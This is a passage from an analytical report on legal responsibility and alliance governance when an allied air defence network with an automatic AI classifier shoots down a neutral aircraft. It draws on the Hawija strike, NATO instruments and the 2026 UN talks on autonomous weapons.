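If the breach depended on whether B's mistake was reasonable, the classifier's score would not be decisive. Even a correct estimate of a six in a hundred chance of error does not make firing reasonable, and no rule of law sets an acceptable error rate. A tribunal would ask what else B could feasibly have checked in 25 seconds, such as the aircraft's transponder or published flight plan, and what testing B had done in the months before. If B had never tested its classifier on neutral aircraft, it would struggle to call the mistake reasonable.

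| State | Likely defence | Likely reply | Deciding facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | It supplied data under a standing agreement, and its own rule did not allow the shot | It knew that launchers fired automatically on its tracks | What A knew about earlier errors |
| B | C's commander controlled the engagement, and the mistake was reasonable | B's soldiers operated the launcher under B's threshold | Who could stop or reset the launcher, and how B had tested it |
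| C | The weapon was B's, and C was defending itself | C configured the network that made the shot possible | C's orders and settings, and whether C acted for itself or for the alliance |

A's reliance on its 40-second procedure would have little legal effect, because the procedure is a national rule and bypassing it breaches no obligation to the neutral country. The procedure does help to show that A did not intend to assist an automatic engagement. A's strongest defence is probably that it lacked knowledge of the circumstances. It may have known that B's launcher could fire by itself, but not that the launcher would fire unlawfully at this aircraft.

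That defence could weaken with time. If B's launcher had locked on to two airliners in the previous week and B had reported both errors to its partners, A would have continued its feed knowing of the danger. Article 16 might still not apply, since knowing of a risk is less than knowing of an unlawful act. But each further incident would make it harder for A to call the next one unforeseeable.

C's responsibility is less certain than B's. Its officers are state organs too, so C answers for the orders they gave and the settings they chose. If those settings directed B's launcher to fire at everything above 0.90, C took part in the engagement. If C only provided a connection and left each ally to apply its own rule, its role looks more like assistance. C might also argue that its commander was acting for the alliance. Part of the claim would then be against the alliance, which national courts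 may treat as immune.

Proof may matter more than any of these rules, because the three governments hold the logs. In 1949, the International Court of Justice ruled on a case about mines in Albanian waters that had damaged British warships. Because Albania had exclusive control of its territory, the court let Britain rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence. The neutral country could ask for the same allowance. Inference would work well against B, whose missile left wreckage, but less well against A, because the wreckage would not show whose radar had supplied the track.

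### The Dutch strike on Hawija

An ally can also carry out a strike while its partners hold the information about the target. On the night of 2–3 June 2015, two Dutch F-16s bombed a factory in Hawija, Iraq, where Islamic State built car bombs. The buildings contained far more explosives than the planners knew, and a huge second explosion killed at least 70 civilians. The Dutch public learned only in 2019 that its air force was responsible. Hawija is evidence about shared intelligence and not about AI, because people made every decision.

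The official inquiry, led by the former minister Winnie Sorgdrager, reported in January 2025 and restated its main findings in an addendum a year later (Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija, 2026). It found that the intelligence services had missed the explosives. It also found that both American and Dutch personnel should have known that people lived in the industrial area, where displaced families had also taken shelter. The responsible American commander knew that intelligence was limited and homes were close, and the inquiry concluded that he had knowingly accepted a risk because car bombs were killing so many Iraqis.

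The Dutch red card holder at the coalition's air headquarters in Qatar had no military lawyer to advise him and no Dutch intelligence officer to assess the evidence. The United States shared its underlying intelligence only within the Five Eyes group, which also includes Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The Dutch made one change to the plan, moving the attack from nine in the evening to midnight to reduce the danger to civilians. DutchNews' *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025) reports that an American investigation had indicated to them that civilian casualties were unlikely at night.

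The Dutch had known about the weakness for months. In October 2014 a Dutch serviceman in Qatar wrote that he had to trust the American estimate of civilian harm for a strike because he was not allowed to see the calculation. That month the military intelligence service gave the chief of defence five options for the mission. All but the existing arrangement required many more staff. A later memo estimated that the change would require dozens of full-time posts, several million euros and nine months to a year of preparation. But the government had already told parliament how many troops it would send, and extra intelligence staff would have exceeded that number. The service joined the coalition's target development work only in mid-2016. The Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija concluded that the Dutch legal check had rested on trust.

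This finding shows a weakness in the red card. The Dutch officer had the authority and the time to refuse, unlike anyone in the three-state case, but he could not see the facts that might have given him a reason to. According to DutchNews, Hennis, the defence minister at the time, had told MPs that the pilot could have aborted the mission, but the inquiry found that the pilot had no say.

Record-keeping after the strike was also poor. Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike* (2025) reports that the Dutch detachment commander ticked "no" on a form asking whether he suspected civilian harm, because he had no hard evidence. He later told the inquiry that he had considered civilian deaths possible as soon as he saw the footage. The ministry said that video from the following morning had been worthless and that someone had recorded over it. In March 2025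 the video turned up at Leeuwarden air base, and it showed a flattened industrial area and wrecked homes. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, reports that the Netherlands seems not to have had the full American investigation into civilian casualties.

The case shows that attribution and liability are separate questions. Nobody disputes that the Dutch air force dropped the bombs, but the government maintains that the strike was lawful and that the state is not liable. It agreed to a €4 million scheme for the area after a vote in parliament. In January 2026 its defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, apologised in Iraq for "an error based on inaccurate intelligence" (Shafaq News, *Netherlands admits "error" in deadly 2015 Hawija airstrike*, 2026). His successor, Dilan Yeşilgöz, refused in June to pay individual victims. Metro's *Defensie blijft tegen individuele compensatie Hawija* (2026) reports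 that she feared setting a precedent, although two of the governing parties were open to payments.

Relatives have sued the state. Steendam Visser (2024) describes their case as pending before the district court in The Hague, and Airwars still listed it as a major compensation case in 2025. The minister's denial of liability is the government's position, not a court ruling.

An earlier judgment suggests how the case could depend on evidence. In 2007 Dutch forces serving in the NATO-led mission in Afghanistan bombed a residential compound in the Chora valley. The Rechtbank Den Haag (2022) treated the Netherlands as responsible for the bombing and rejected its argument that the claim came too late. The court held the state liable because the state had not adequately substantiated its view that the compound was a military target. A government that relied on an ally's secret intelligence could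 find that burden hard to meet, even if it had acted reasonably on what it was told.

The Netherlands has since put more lawyers and intelligence staff in coalition headquarters, and it plans to seek letters of intent from regular partners on how they will report civilian casualties. These changes would help a state in B's position ask better questions, but would not give it a right to the answers. Brekelmans acknowledged that countries outside the Five Eyes will probably continue to depend on others' intelligence.

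### Allies with different duties

The same act may also breach different rules depending on which ally commits it. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains the most detailed rules on choosing targets and protecting civilians. All of NATO's 32 members are parties except the United States and Turkey, which accept many of the same rules as customary law. The American reservation about buildings whose use is in doubt, mentioned in the first section, is one of the remaining differences.

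Article 36 of the protocol requires each party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party but has reviewed its weapons under its own policy since the 1970s, so members and non-members differ less in practice than the treaty list suggests. Neither the protocol nor American policy requires a state to show its review to an ally.

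This procedure is poorly suited to a shared kill chain. B would review its launcher and classifier, and A might review its radar if it considered the radar part of a weapon. The system that shot down the aircraft linked all of these through C's network. Possibly none of the three states adopted that combination as a new weapon, so all could have completed their reviews without anyone asking how B's classifier performed on A's data.

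Software updates also complicate weapon reviews. The International Committee of the Red Cross's 2006 guide to these reviews advises states to repeat them when a modification alters a weapon's function. A new warhead is easy to recognise as such a change, but retraining a classifier on a month of new tracks might change which aircraft it labels as missiles without changing the launcher's stated function.

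Allies also differ in their exposure to human rights claims. European members of NATO have accepted the European Court of Human Rights and the United States has not, so relatives of the dead crew could try to sue B in Strasbourg if it were European but not if it were American. They might not succeed. In 2001 the court rejected a claim over NATO's bombing of Belgrade's television station, ruling that the victims were outside the member states' jurisdiction. Russia lost the MH17 case, but partly because it controlled the area where the airliner was shot down.

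### A precedent from cluster munitions

Allies have already negotiated one rule for fighting beside a partner that uses a weapon they have banned. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, adopted in 2008, forbids its members to use these weapons or help anyone else use them. The United States did not join, but many of its allies wanted to join without giving up joint operations with it, so the negotiators added Article 21 to allow these operations.

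Under this article, a member may join military operations with states outside the convention that might use cluster munitions. The member still may not use, make, stockpile or transfer the weapons itself, or expressly request their use where it has "exclusive control" over the choice of munitions. It must also tell its partners about its obligations under the convention and make its best efforts to discourage them from using the weapons.

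The compromise kept allies together but left the ban on assistance unclear. Human Rights Watch argues that Article 21 permits members to take part in joint operations but not to help with cluster munition attacks during them. Canada read the article more permissively, and its 2014 law protects Canadian personnel on combined operations who direct or authorise an activity that may involve an ally's use of the weapons. Human Rights Watch's reading would let a Canadian officer share a headquarters with American forces but not approve a cluster munition strike, which Canada's reading perhaps allows.

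A similar clause for autonomous weapons might let A stay on the network but forbid it to fire without human approval or to ask B for an automatic shot. The clause would need to be more precise than Article 21 on two points. First, there may be no one on a shared network with exclusive control over the choice, so a ban limited to cases of exclusive control would seldom apply. Second, the convention does not settle whether supplying a radar track, the only thing A did, counts as assistance.

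The comparison also fails in practice, because an inspector can recognise a cluster bomb by sight, but B's launcher would look the same whether it was waiting for an officer's approval or firing by itself. A crew could also change the setting in seconds. No treaty yet bans autonomous weapons as such, although governments have discussed one at the UN. A's objection would therefore rest on its own policy unless the allies had turned it into an agreement.

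### Is there a responsibility gap?

Philosophers identified a possible gap in responsibility before armies used today's AI. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that people cannot fairly be blamed for a learning machine's behaviour if they could neither predict nor control it. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He concluded that neither the programmer, nor the commanding officer, nor the machine itself could properly bear responsibility for an atrocity that the machine had chosen to commit. Since he thought a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, he considered such weapons unethical to use.

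The usual legal reply to the claim that nobody would be responsible is that a state can be responsible without intent or fault. The International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility contain no general requirement of either, so a government cannot avoid responsibility by proving that the weapon's action surprised its officers. If an obligation forbids a result and the state's weapon causes it, the state is responsible.

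Victims may know which state acted and still be owed nothing, because many rules of war require care rather than a particular result. Commanders must take feasible precautions and judge whether expected civilian harm would be excessive, so a careful state whose machine makes an unforeseeable error may have broken no rule. In *War Torts* (2016), Rebecca Crootof argues that states should pay for serious violations by autonomous weapons even when no individual is guilty of a crime. Governments have not adopted such a rule.

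Sparrow's concern also still applies in part, because compensation from B's taxpayers does not make any person blameworthy. But he was writing about machines that choose their own ends. B's officers chose the area, the threshold and the classifier, and they could have tested the classifier on neutral aircraft. They may deserve blame for those choices even if they could not have predicted the particular shot.

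Criminal law makes it much harder to act on that blame. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge, and an honest mistake about the facts can remove both. An officer who set the threshold at 0.90 meant to destroy missiles. Commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, but only if a subordinate committed one. A launcher cannot commit a crime, and its crew may have done what their orders required.

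A case without AI shows how high this barrier is. On 4 September 2009 Colonel Georg Klein, a German officer in NATO's Afghan force, ordered American aircraft to bomb two fuel tankers that the Taliban had seized near Kunduz. The bombs killed many civilians who had gathered around the tankers. German prosecutors knew from the start that Klein had given the order, but they closed their investigation in 2010 for lack of criminal intent, because he had believed that only insurgents were present. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights found that Germany had investigated adequately.

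With an autonomous weapon, there might also be no one who, like Klein, decided on the particular target. It would be easier to prosecute an officer who knew that the classifier was labelling neutral aircraft as missiles and left automatic fire switched on. Knowing that such a death was practically certain could amount to intent. If the officer knew only that it was possible, the Rome Statute would probably not apply, though some national offences of negligence or neglect of duty might.

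Even those offences would be hard to prove across three countries. Each state normally prosecutes its own troops, so a prosecutor in B could charge the officer who chose the threshold but would need A's and C's cooperation to show what warnings that officer had received. If C's staff had noticed the classifier's errors but failed to report them, B's officer would have lacked the knowledge that makes the act a crime, while C's staff would not have fired anything.

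## What alliances can do now to constrain a member

A court might make B pay for the lost aircraft, but only years later. States A and C would rather have stopped the shot, or made B change its launcher's settings before it fired again. Allies might use several instruments, from consultation in NATO's top council to a threat to withhold software. To judge each instrument, A would need to know whether it binds B, whether it works before or after the launcher fires, whether it lets A see the evidence, and whether B could face a penalty for ignoring it.

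### Consultation in the North Atlantic Council

The North Atlantic Council makes every decision by consensus, so B could block any decision about its own launcher. The North Atlantic Treaty has no procedure for suspending or expelling a member. Article 4 lets a government ask for consultations when it believes a member's security is under threat. Article 5 promises help to a member that comes under armed attack, but each government decides for itself what help is necessary. A could use that freedom to stay out of a war that B's shot had started, but it could not get the Council to order B to switch the launcher off.

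The Council has already dealt with a member that shot down a non-member's aircraft. On 24 November 2015 Turkish fighters destroyed a Russian bomber near the Syrian border. Turkey said the bomber had spent 17 seconds in its airspace, and Russia denied that it had entered at all. The Council met the same day. Jens Stoltenberg, then NATO's secretary general, said assessments from several allies were consistent with Turkey's account. He expressed solidarity with Turkey and called for calm. The Turkish pilots had fired under national rules, which the other members had no say in, but within hours those members were publicly supporting Turkey.

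In November 2022 a missile killed two people in Przewodów, a Polish village near the border with Ukraine. If Russia had fired it deliberately, the allies would have faced a decision about Article 5. The North Atlantic Council met the next day, and NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, said that it was probably a stray Ukrainian air defence missile. Ukraine's president disputed this, but the alarm subsided.

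In both cases members quickly compared evidence, mostly about whose aircraft or missile had been where, and tried to prevent a wider conflict. A could probably expect no more than that from the Council after B's shot. B would have to volunteer its classifier's records, because the Council could not compel it to share them. The Council can penalize a member by withholding political support, but in 2015 it gave that support at once. Members may do the same for B, even if they are angry in private, because a public split would help their adversary.

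### The Supreme Allied Commander's orders

The Supreme Allied Commander Europe, who has always been an American officer, can act faster than the Council because governments delegate powers to him in advance. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, governments let him alert and prepare the alliance's rapid reaction force on his own authority, though the Council still decided whether to deploy it. He is also responsible for air policing in peacetime, when an allied operations centre can send one country's fighters to identify an aircraft over another's territory. But if terrorists hijack an airliner, the government of the country it is flying over decides whether to shoot it down.

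His air defence commanders have an instrument that could have prevented the shot in the three-state case. They control missile batteries through three standard orders:

- **Weapons free:** crews may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly.
- **Weapons tight:** crews may fire only at objects they have identified as hostile.
- **Weapons hold:** crews may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order.

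A weapons free order would have allowed B's shot, since nobody had identified the neutral aircraft as friendly. A weapons hold order would have ruled it out unless C's claim of self-defence applied. A weapons tight order is the difficult case, because officers could disagree over whether a label with 94% confidence identifies an object as hostile. A commander could settle this by specifying the confidence required, or by forbidding automatic fire while the order is in force.

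Rules of engagement give the alliance a similar power. NATO commanders request rules from a common catalogue, and the Council authorises them. A government may give its own forces stricter rules but not looser ones. The Council could therefore approve a rule for an operation that no launcher may fire automatically on another ally's radar track, and B's troops on that operation would have to follow it. B would have to agree to the rule in the Council, but it might do so to keep receiving A's radar tracks. Because NATO classifies the rules for each operation, outsiders cannot tell whether it has ever adopted one like this.

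These orders are the alliance's strongest formal constraint because they are binding and take effect before anyone fires. They apply only to forces that a government has placed under NATO's command. A battery that stays under national command follows national orders, even if it receives NATO's radar picture. When B's battery is under NATO command, the commander can demand a report, stop using the battery or complain to B's government, but only B can discipline the crew.

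### Principles, a board and a plan

NATO adopted its first AI strategy in October 2021, with six principles of responsible use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. A revised strategy in 2024 kept the principles and called for testing facilities across the alliance.

The principles are political commitments, and they leave a government considerable discretion. Governability, for example, includes the ability to detect unintended consequences and to switch off a system that behaves in an unintended way. B could have a working off switch and so comply, even though nobody had time to use it. Traceability calls for ways to verify and validate a system, but each country can use its own, so B could check its own classifier and never show A the results.

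NATO could leave members less room for interpretation by issuing more detailed guidance, which CSIS says each principle needs. CSIS also says this guidance is hard to write because members judge ethical questions and threats differently and have different infrastructure.

The allies created the Data and AI Review Board in October 2022 to put the principles into practice. The board oversees responsible use across the alliance and, as CSIS notes, gives governments, companies and academics a place to discuss it. In early 2023 its members began work on a certification standard, hoping to finish it that year. A common standard would help A ask better questions about B's launcher. The board's published tasks do not include inspecting a member's weapons, investigating an accident or ordering a government to withdraw a system.

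NATO's defence ministers also endorsed the Autonomy Implementation Plan that month. Its public summary sets out how members should adopt autonomous systems that work together and comply with the six principles. The summary contains no common confidence threshold and no rule on who must approve an engagement. The plan has probably had more effect on what governments buy and practise with than on when they may fire.

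Agreement on the principles may also be weakening. The International Centre for Defence and Security (2026), an Estonian research organisation, argues that NATO's unity on military AI depended on American leadership. European governments assumed that weapons they bought from the United States would keep complying with the shared principles. The centre says Washington has since set aside many of the concerns behind NATO's strategy because of its competition with China, and now prioritises speed. The principles still stand, and the United States has not renounced them. But NATO cannot enforce its AI standards, so if a member changes its priorities, the others can only try to persuade it.

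### Technical standards

NATO's technical standards have had more effect than its AI principles on how allied weapons behave. Governments ratify each standard separately and may attach reservations, so the legal obligation is weak. The practical pressure is stronger, because a radar or launcher that does not meet a standard may be unable to exchange data with other allied systems.

Two existing standards show what this method can do. One, for controlling uncrewed aircraft, has five levels. At the first, an ally receives data indirectly from another country's aircraft. At the second, it receives the data directly. At the third, it can operate the sensors or other payload, and at the fourth it can fly the aircraft. At the fifth, it can also launch and recover it. Allies can therefore agree precisely how much control to hand over, but the levels do not determine which government must answer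 for what the aircraft does.

The other standard governs Link 16, a data link that allied aircraft, ships and missile units use to share tracks. Its messages identify the unit that reports a track, and normally the unit with the best data on an object reports it. If A, B and C had kept their message logs, investigators could establish that A's radar had supplied the track. Engineers designed the link to share a picture of the battlefield and coordinate engagements, not to explain how B's classifier arrived at 0.94 or to enforce A's rule on human approval.

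A standard can constrain B's equipment before it fires and help investigators afterwards, but only on the points that engineers and governments chose to standardise. Confidence scores are hard to standardise because two classifiers can send a score of 0.94 in the same format when one has been right 94% of the time in realistic tests and the other only 70%. Sharing the score would falsely reassure A unless the allies had also agreed how to test the software that produced it.

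### Maven and the Eastern Flank network

In March 2025 NATO's Communications and Information Agency bought a version of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting platform, for the alliance's operational headquarters. The purchase took about six months, which is very fast for NATO.

With this purchase, NATO began operating AI itself as well as writing principles for its members. It can decide who has access to its own version of Maven, what records the system keeps and how officers must check the system's recommendations. If a NATO headquarters used it to prepare a bad target, investigators would at least have one place to start looking for evidence. But a member could still use its own national version under different rules, and NATO would depend on Palantir to explain faults in the software.

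A more ambitious network is planned for the alliance's border with Russia and Belarus. In July 2025 General Christopher Donahue, the commander of US Army forces in Europe, presented the Eastern Flank Deterrence Line, now called the Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative, which would begin in the Baltic states. Land forces would share data through Maven and use launchers that work with one another's systems. In January 2026 Thomas Lowin, a German general at NATO's land headquarters, told the newspaper *Welt am Sonntag* about a planned border zone with many sensors and uncrewed weapons, which planners hope to have ready by the end of 2027. He said people would make the final decision to use weapons.

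If NATO turns that assurance into an operating rule for every weapon on the network, it rules out B's fully automatic shot, but it does not settle which country supplies the person who decides. If five countries each contribute radars and launchers, and any radar can guide any launcher, there are 20 combinations in which one country's radar guides another's weapon. With eight countries there are 56. Allies could negotiate these permissions pair by pair, but a crew would struggle to remember them under attack. A single rule for the network would be easier to follow, so the choice of rule would matter a great deal to the most cautious member.

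If designed well, the network could help A by applying A's conditions to every track A supplies and keeping a common log of each engagement. But if the designers focus on firing quickly, A's radar may become essential to weapons A does not control. Public descriptions of the initiative emphasize speed and shared data and give few details about national permissions.

### Arrangements outside NATO

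Several other arrangements help allies understand one another's systems, but they give no government the right to stop a partner's weapon. The Pentagon started the AI Partnership for Defense with 12 other countries in 2020, mainly so that officials could compare policies and experience. In 2023, the United States introduced the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states endorsed. Those states pledged to have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses and to be able to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding and has no inspectors. It was also an American project, so its influence over American policy depends largely on whether a later administration values it.

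AUKUS gives its members more evidence about each other's AI. In a trial in Britain in April 2023, the three partners exchanged AI models and retrained them during the exercise. Engineers who have retrained an ally's model know more about its weaknesses than officials who have read the ally's policy. If B's partners had worked on its classifier in this way, they might have discovered how it labelled neutral aircraft. They could then have warned B, but could not have forced it to act on the warning.

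The United States and Britain announced an AI and autonomy partnership on 22 September 2026. According to War on the Rocks (2026), its aims are to help the two forces operate together, to use AI for defence and to protect critical infrastructure. These aims will bring the two countries' systems closer together. They do not include common limits on automatic fire, but a partnership of this kind could.

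The American alliance with South Korea is the most useful comparison, because the two countries have had to negotiate how one of them would respond to a sudden attack. In November 2010 North Korean artillery killed four people on Yeonpyeong, a South Korean island. Robert Gates, then the US defense secretary, wrote in his memoir that South Korea's original plans for retaliation were disproportionately aggressive, and that American officials spent days on the telephone trying to prevent escalation. South Korea's next defense minister told front-line troops to return fire first and report afterwards.

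In March 2013 the American and South Korean militaries signed a plan that included procedures for consulting each other and responding together to North Korean provocations. They also have a standing Combined Forces Command, under an American general with a South Korean deputy, that answers to both governments. Under the plan, South Korea kept its right to defend itself, but the Americans gained a chance to discuss the likely responses in advance. Neither side has published the details, so it is hard to tell how firmly the plan limits a local commander.

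This arrangement is difficult to copy. It has two members, one main adversary and a powerful ally with thousands of troops stationed there. NATO would have to reach a similar understanding among 32 governments. A smaller group could reach one more easily, and the countries that connect their weapons on the eastern flank may need one long before the rest of the alliance does.

### The UN decision of November 2026

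A treaty could bind B regardless of what its allies thought. Governments have discussed one for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its 128 parties decide by consensus.

The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/57, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), on 1 December by 164 votes to 6, with seven abstentions. In it, governments urged the convention's parties to finish drafting the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". According to an automatic UN transcript, the chair of a group of government experts later told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its report on those elements by consensus on 4 September 2026.

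Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the experts agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons, affirmed that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, and included restrictions on systems that cannot comply with that law. But they dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for weakening the text. Three of the four deleted terms appear in NATO's principles, which the United States accepted in 2021. The United States may distinguish between a political principle among allies and wording that could become law, but the deletion gives allies some reason to ask how firmly it holds to the NATO principles.

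Other NATO members also disagree about the purpose of the talks. Turkey said that the references to human control and judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control of a weapon, according to another UN transcript. It also opposed using the experts' work as the basis for a binding instrument. Belgium, by contrast, joined Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in proposing negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

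Support for negotiations was broad by the time the convention's review conference met in Geneva in November. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour, including 70 of the convention's parties, or about 55% of all parties. In October, 163 states in the General Assembly's disarmament committee had backed a call for negotiations. The New Arab's *Guterres urges legally binding restrictions on 'killer robots' and autonomous weapons* lists five states that voted against it, namely the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. The United States was therefore the only NATO member to vote no.

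The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. Governments agreed to spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument, and their experts will recommend its legal form. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, as saying a binding treaty is "still open; it's not closed". The conference president, Julien Thöni, explained that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

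Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, gives a less favourable account from Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Rauf says the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and that Russia insisted on removing the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". He also says the conference never formally adopted its agenda because Russia objected to the European Union's speaking rights, and that delegates met informally all week. Rauf was giving his personal view, but Nakamitsu confirmed that procedural disputes had prevented the conference from reviewing how states apply the convention.

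Britain, which had previously regarded existing law as sufficient, joined the consensus. UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development* reports a parliamentary answer by Luke Pollard, the defence readiness minister, who said that states would consider whether the law needs codifying or developing and whether a binding protocol is appropriate. Taking part in the talks does not commit Britain to a new treaty, but its position is now somewhat closer to Belgium's than America's is.

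Governments have not yet decided which weapons the instrument will prohibit, which it will only regulate, or whether any of it will be binding. For the three-state case, the most important unsettled point is when humans must exercise judgement. If setting the threshold the night before is enough, B's shot could remain lawful under the new instrument.

Two features of the convention limit what it could do for A. Any party can block a text, so the United States and Russia need not accept more than they want. Each party also chooses which protocols to join, so a binding protocol might apply to A but not to B, and the allies would face the same problem they had with cluster munitions. Rauf expects supporters of a treaty to consider negotiating outside the convention if the new talks fail, as governments did for the cluster munitions ban.

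### Leverage over data, software and supplies

Allies also put pressure on one another outside formal procedures, as the United States has done to Turkey several times. In June 1964 President Lyndon Johnson warned the Turkish prime minister, İsmet İnönü, that Turkey could not use American-supplied weapons to invade Cyprus. He added that NATO's members might not defend Turkey if an invasion brought in the Soviet Union. Turkey held back. When it did invade in 1974, Congress stopped arms deliveries, and Turkey then suspended American operations at bases on its territory. Turkish troops were still on the island when Congress lifted the embargo in 1978.

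In July 2019 the United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 fighter programme for buying a Russian air defence system. American officials feared that the system could help Russia learn how to detect the aircraft. Turkey lost the fighters it had ordered and its role making parts, but it kept the Russian missiles in the years that followed.

Suppliers can thus penalize a member more heavily than NATO can, and Johnson's warning shows that their pressure can work before a government acts. It worked less well on decisions that Turkey had already made. A supplier who learned in peacetime that B had set its threshold at 0.90 might persuade B to raise it. After the aircraft was lost, a threat to withhold supplies could not undo the shot, but it might still lead B to change the setting.

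An ally can withhold data more quickly than weapons. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week while it pressed Kyiv to negotiate with Russia. Ukraine is not a treaty ally, but European governments that rely on American intelligence could hardly ignore the example. A has similar power over B because it can disconnect its radar. But the threat is credible only if A is willing to weaken a defence that probably protects its own people too.

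Withholding software updates is slower and could make matters worse. Suppose a supplier found that B's classifier confused neutral aircraft with missiles, and refused to send a corrected version until B changed its rules. B might keep using the faulty one. The supplier would do better to correct the classifier and withhold something else.

The United States has more leverage of this kind than its allies because many of them depend on its technology. The International Centre for Defence and Security argues that European members must be able to use military AI without the United States, and that they particularly lack their own advanced models. The GLOBSEC US Foundation lists American cloud services, computing power and software among Europe's dependencies. It also warns that NATO and the European Union, which have different priorities, could develop incompatible AI systems through an "unmanaged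 decoupling". Building their own systems would make Europeans harder for Washington to coerce, but those systems might also be harder to connect to American ones.

British officials worry about depending on American AI and about having enough access to test it. War on the Rocks reports anxiety in Westminster about a "kill switch", the possibility that the United States might cut off AI that British forces were using in an operation. An accidental failure abroad could have the same effect. Britain also has little leverage over American AI companies, and its evaluators' access to their models depends on trust and goodwill. The access problem matters more for accountability, because British experts who cannot test a model may be unable to establish why it made a mistake.

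Withholding software, spare parts or access can work as a kill switch. The American office that manages the F-35 said in March 2025 that the aircraft has no kill switch, but its foreign owners still need American software and spare parts. Access to an AI model that runs on a company's servers could end much faster, because the company would only have to close the account. President Trump's June memorandum protects American troops, but not British ones, from being cut off by a supplier. Part of the British concern is that Washington itself would order the cut-off.

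A few allies are trying to reduce this dependence. France is developing its own AI and cloud services. In August 2026 Britain became the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, which will let it train military systems on battlefield data. More independence would protect Britain from American pressure, but it would also leave the United States with less influence if a British system acted without clear authority.

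### The instruments compared

The table applies A's four questions to B's launcher.

| Instrument | Does it bind B? | Before or after the shot? | Can A see the evidence? | Can it impose a cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Atlantic Council | Only with B's agreement | Both, but too slow during an engagement | What members choose to share | Loss of political support |
| NATO commander's orders and rules of engagement | Yes, for forces under NATO command | Before | Reports through the chain of command | NATO can stop using the battery; only B can punish its crew |
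| AI principles, review board and autonomy plan | Politically | Mostly before | No right to B's records | No |
| Technical standards | On the points B accepts | Before, with logs useful afterwards | Some message data | A system that does not comply may be unable to connect |
| NATO's Maven and the planned Eastern Flank network | NATO can set rules for its own system; network rules are not public | Before, if designers build the rules in | Potentially, through common logs | Loss of access |
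| US–South Korean response plan | Details are not public | Before | Through a combined headquarters | Mainly American leverage |
| AUKUS, the US–UK partnership and the AI Partnership for Defense | No common firing rule announced | Mostly before | Some, through joint trials | Less cooperation |
| Political declaration on military AI | No | Before | No | Reputation only |
| Future UN instrument | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
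| Withholding data, software or supplies | No, but B may comply | Either, though not within seconds | A supplier may learn a great deal | Yes, sometimes a severe one |

### Is national control the problem?

Governments designed the alliance so that they could refuse one another. When the North Atlantic Treaty was being written, American senators insisted on wording that would not automatically commit the United States to war, and the other members gained the same freedom. Caveats and vetoes have since annoyed many commanders, but without them some governments would have sent no troops. A member that had to give up control of its automated weapons might buy fewer of them or keep them off the shared network. Either choice could leave the alliance less safe than B's threshold does.

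A front-line state can add that it will suffer first if a defence waits for a distant ally's approval. NATO has long maintained that separate British, French and American decisions on nuclear weapons strengthen deterrence, because an enemy has to consider what each government might do. Different rules for air defence could help deter an attacker by creating similar uncertainty.

The nuclear comparison is weak, however, because it concerns political leaders who can weigh a particular crisis. Uncertainty about what a prime minister will decide may make an attacker more cautious, but a neutral pilot who strays towards B's launcher knows nothing about its settings and so has no chance to be cautious.

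If sovereignty is a reason to respect B's threshold, it is equally a reason to respect A's rule on human approval. On a shared network, leaving every government to its own rules favours the permissive state.

B could answer that A accepted this when it connected its radar and can disconnect at any time. That is a fair reply if A knew how the launcher worked and could disconnect without losing its protection. A's agreement counts for much less if B kept the threshold secret or if A has no other air defence.

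The gap in alliance authority is therefore limited to certain situations. During a NATO operation, the commander's orders and common rules of engagement could settle most of the three-state case if they covered automatic fire. The allies are more exposed in the first days of a crisis, when they may already share radar data while their batteries remain under national command. Each government can then change its own launcher's settings without asking anyone, and no NATO officer has the authority to change them back.

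## Proposed mechanisms and how they would work

A, B and C could close this gap in authority by agreeing before a crisis how their settings will work together. Oktenli proposes four measures. Before a shared system enters service, each state would declare its threshold in a form that software can read. The system would apply the strictest declared threshold by default and log which one it applied at the moment of action. The allies would also use their exercises to rehearse disagreements over thresholds. Each measure involves choices that favour some allies over others.

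### What a declaration would contain

In Global Security Review, Oktenli calls such a declaration a national authority profile. It would list the kinds of engagement a country's systems may carry out, the conditions that trigger human review and the means of stopping a pending action. An air defence network would probably need at least the six entries in the table below, which are filled in from the facts of the three-state case.

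| Entry | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target class | Any inbound object | Missiles and drones | Any inbound object |
| Area | Not stated | A pre-approved area | Not stated |
| Minimum confidence | None; an officer judges | 0.90 | Not stated |
| Who approves | An officer, for each engagement | Nobody, once the conditions are met | Nobody, in self-defence |
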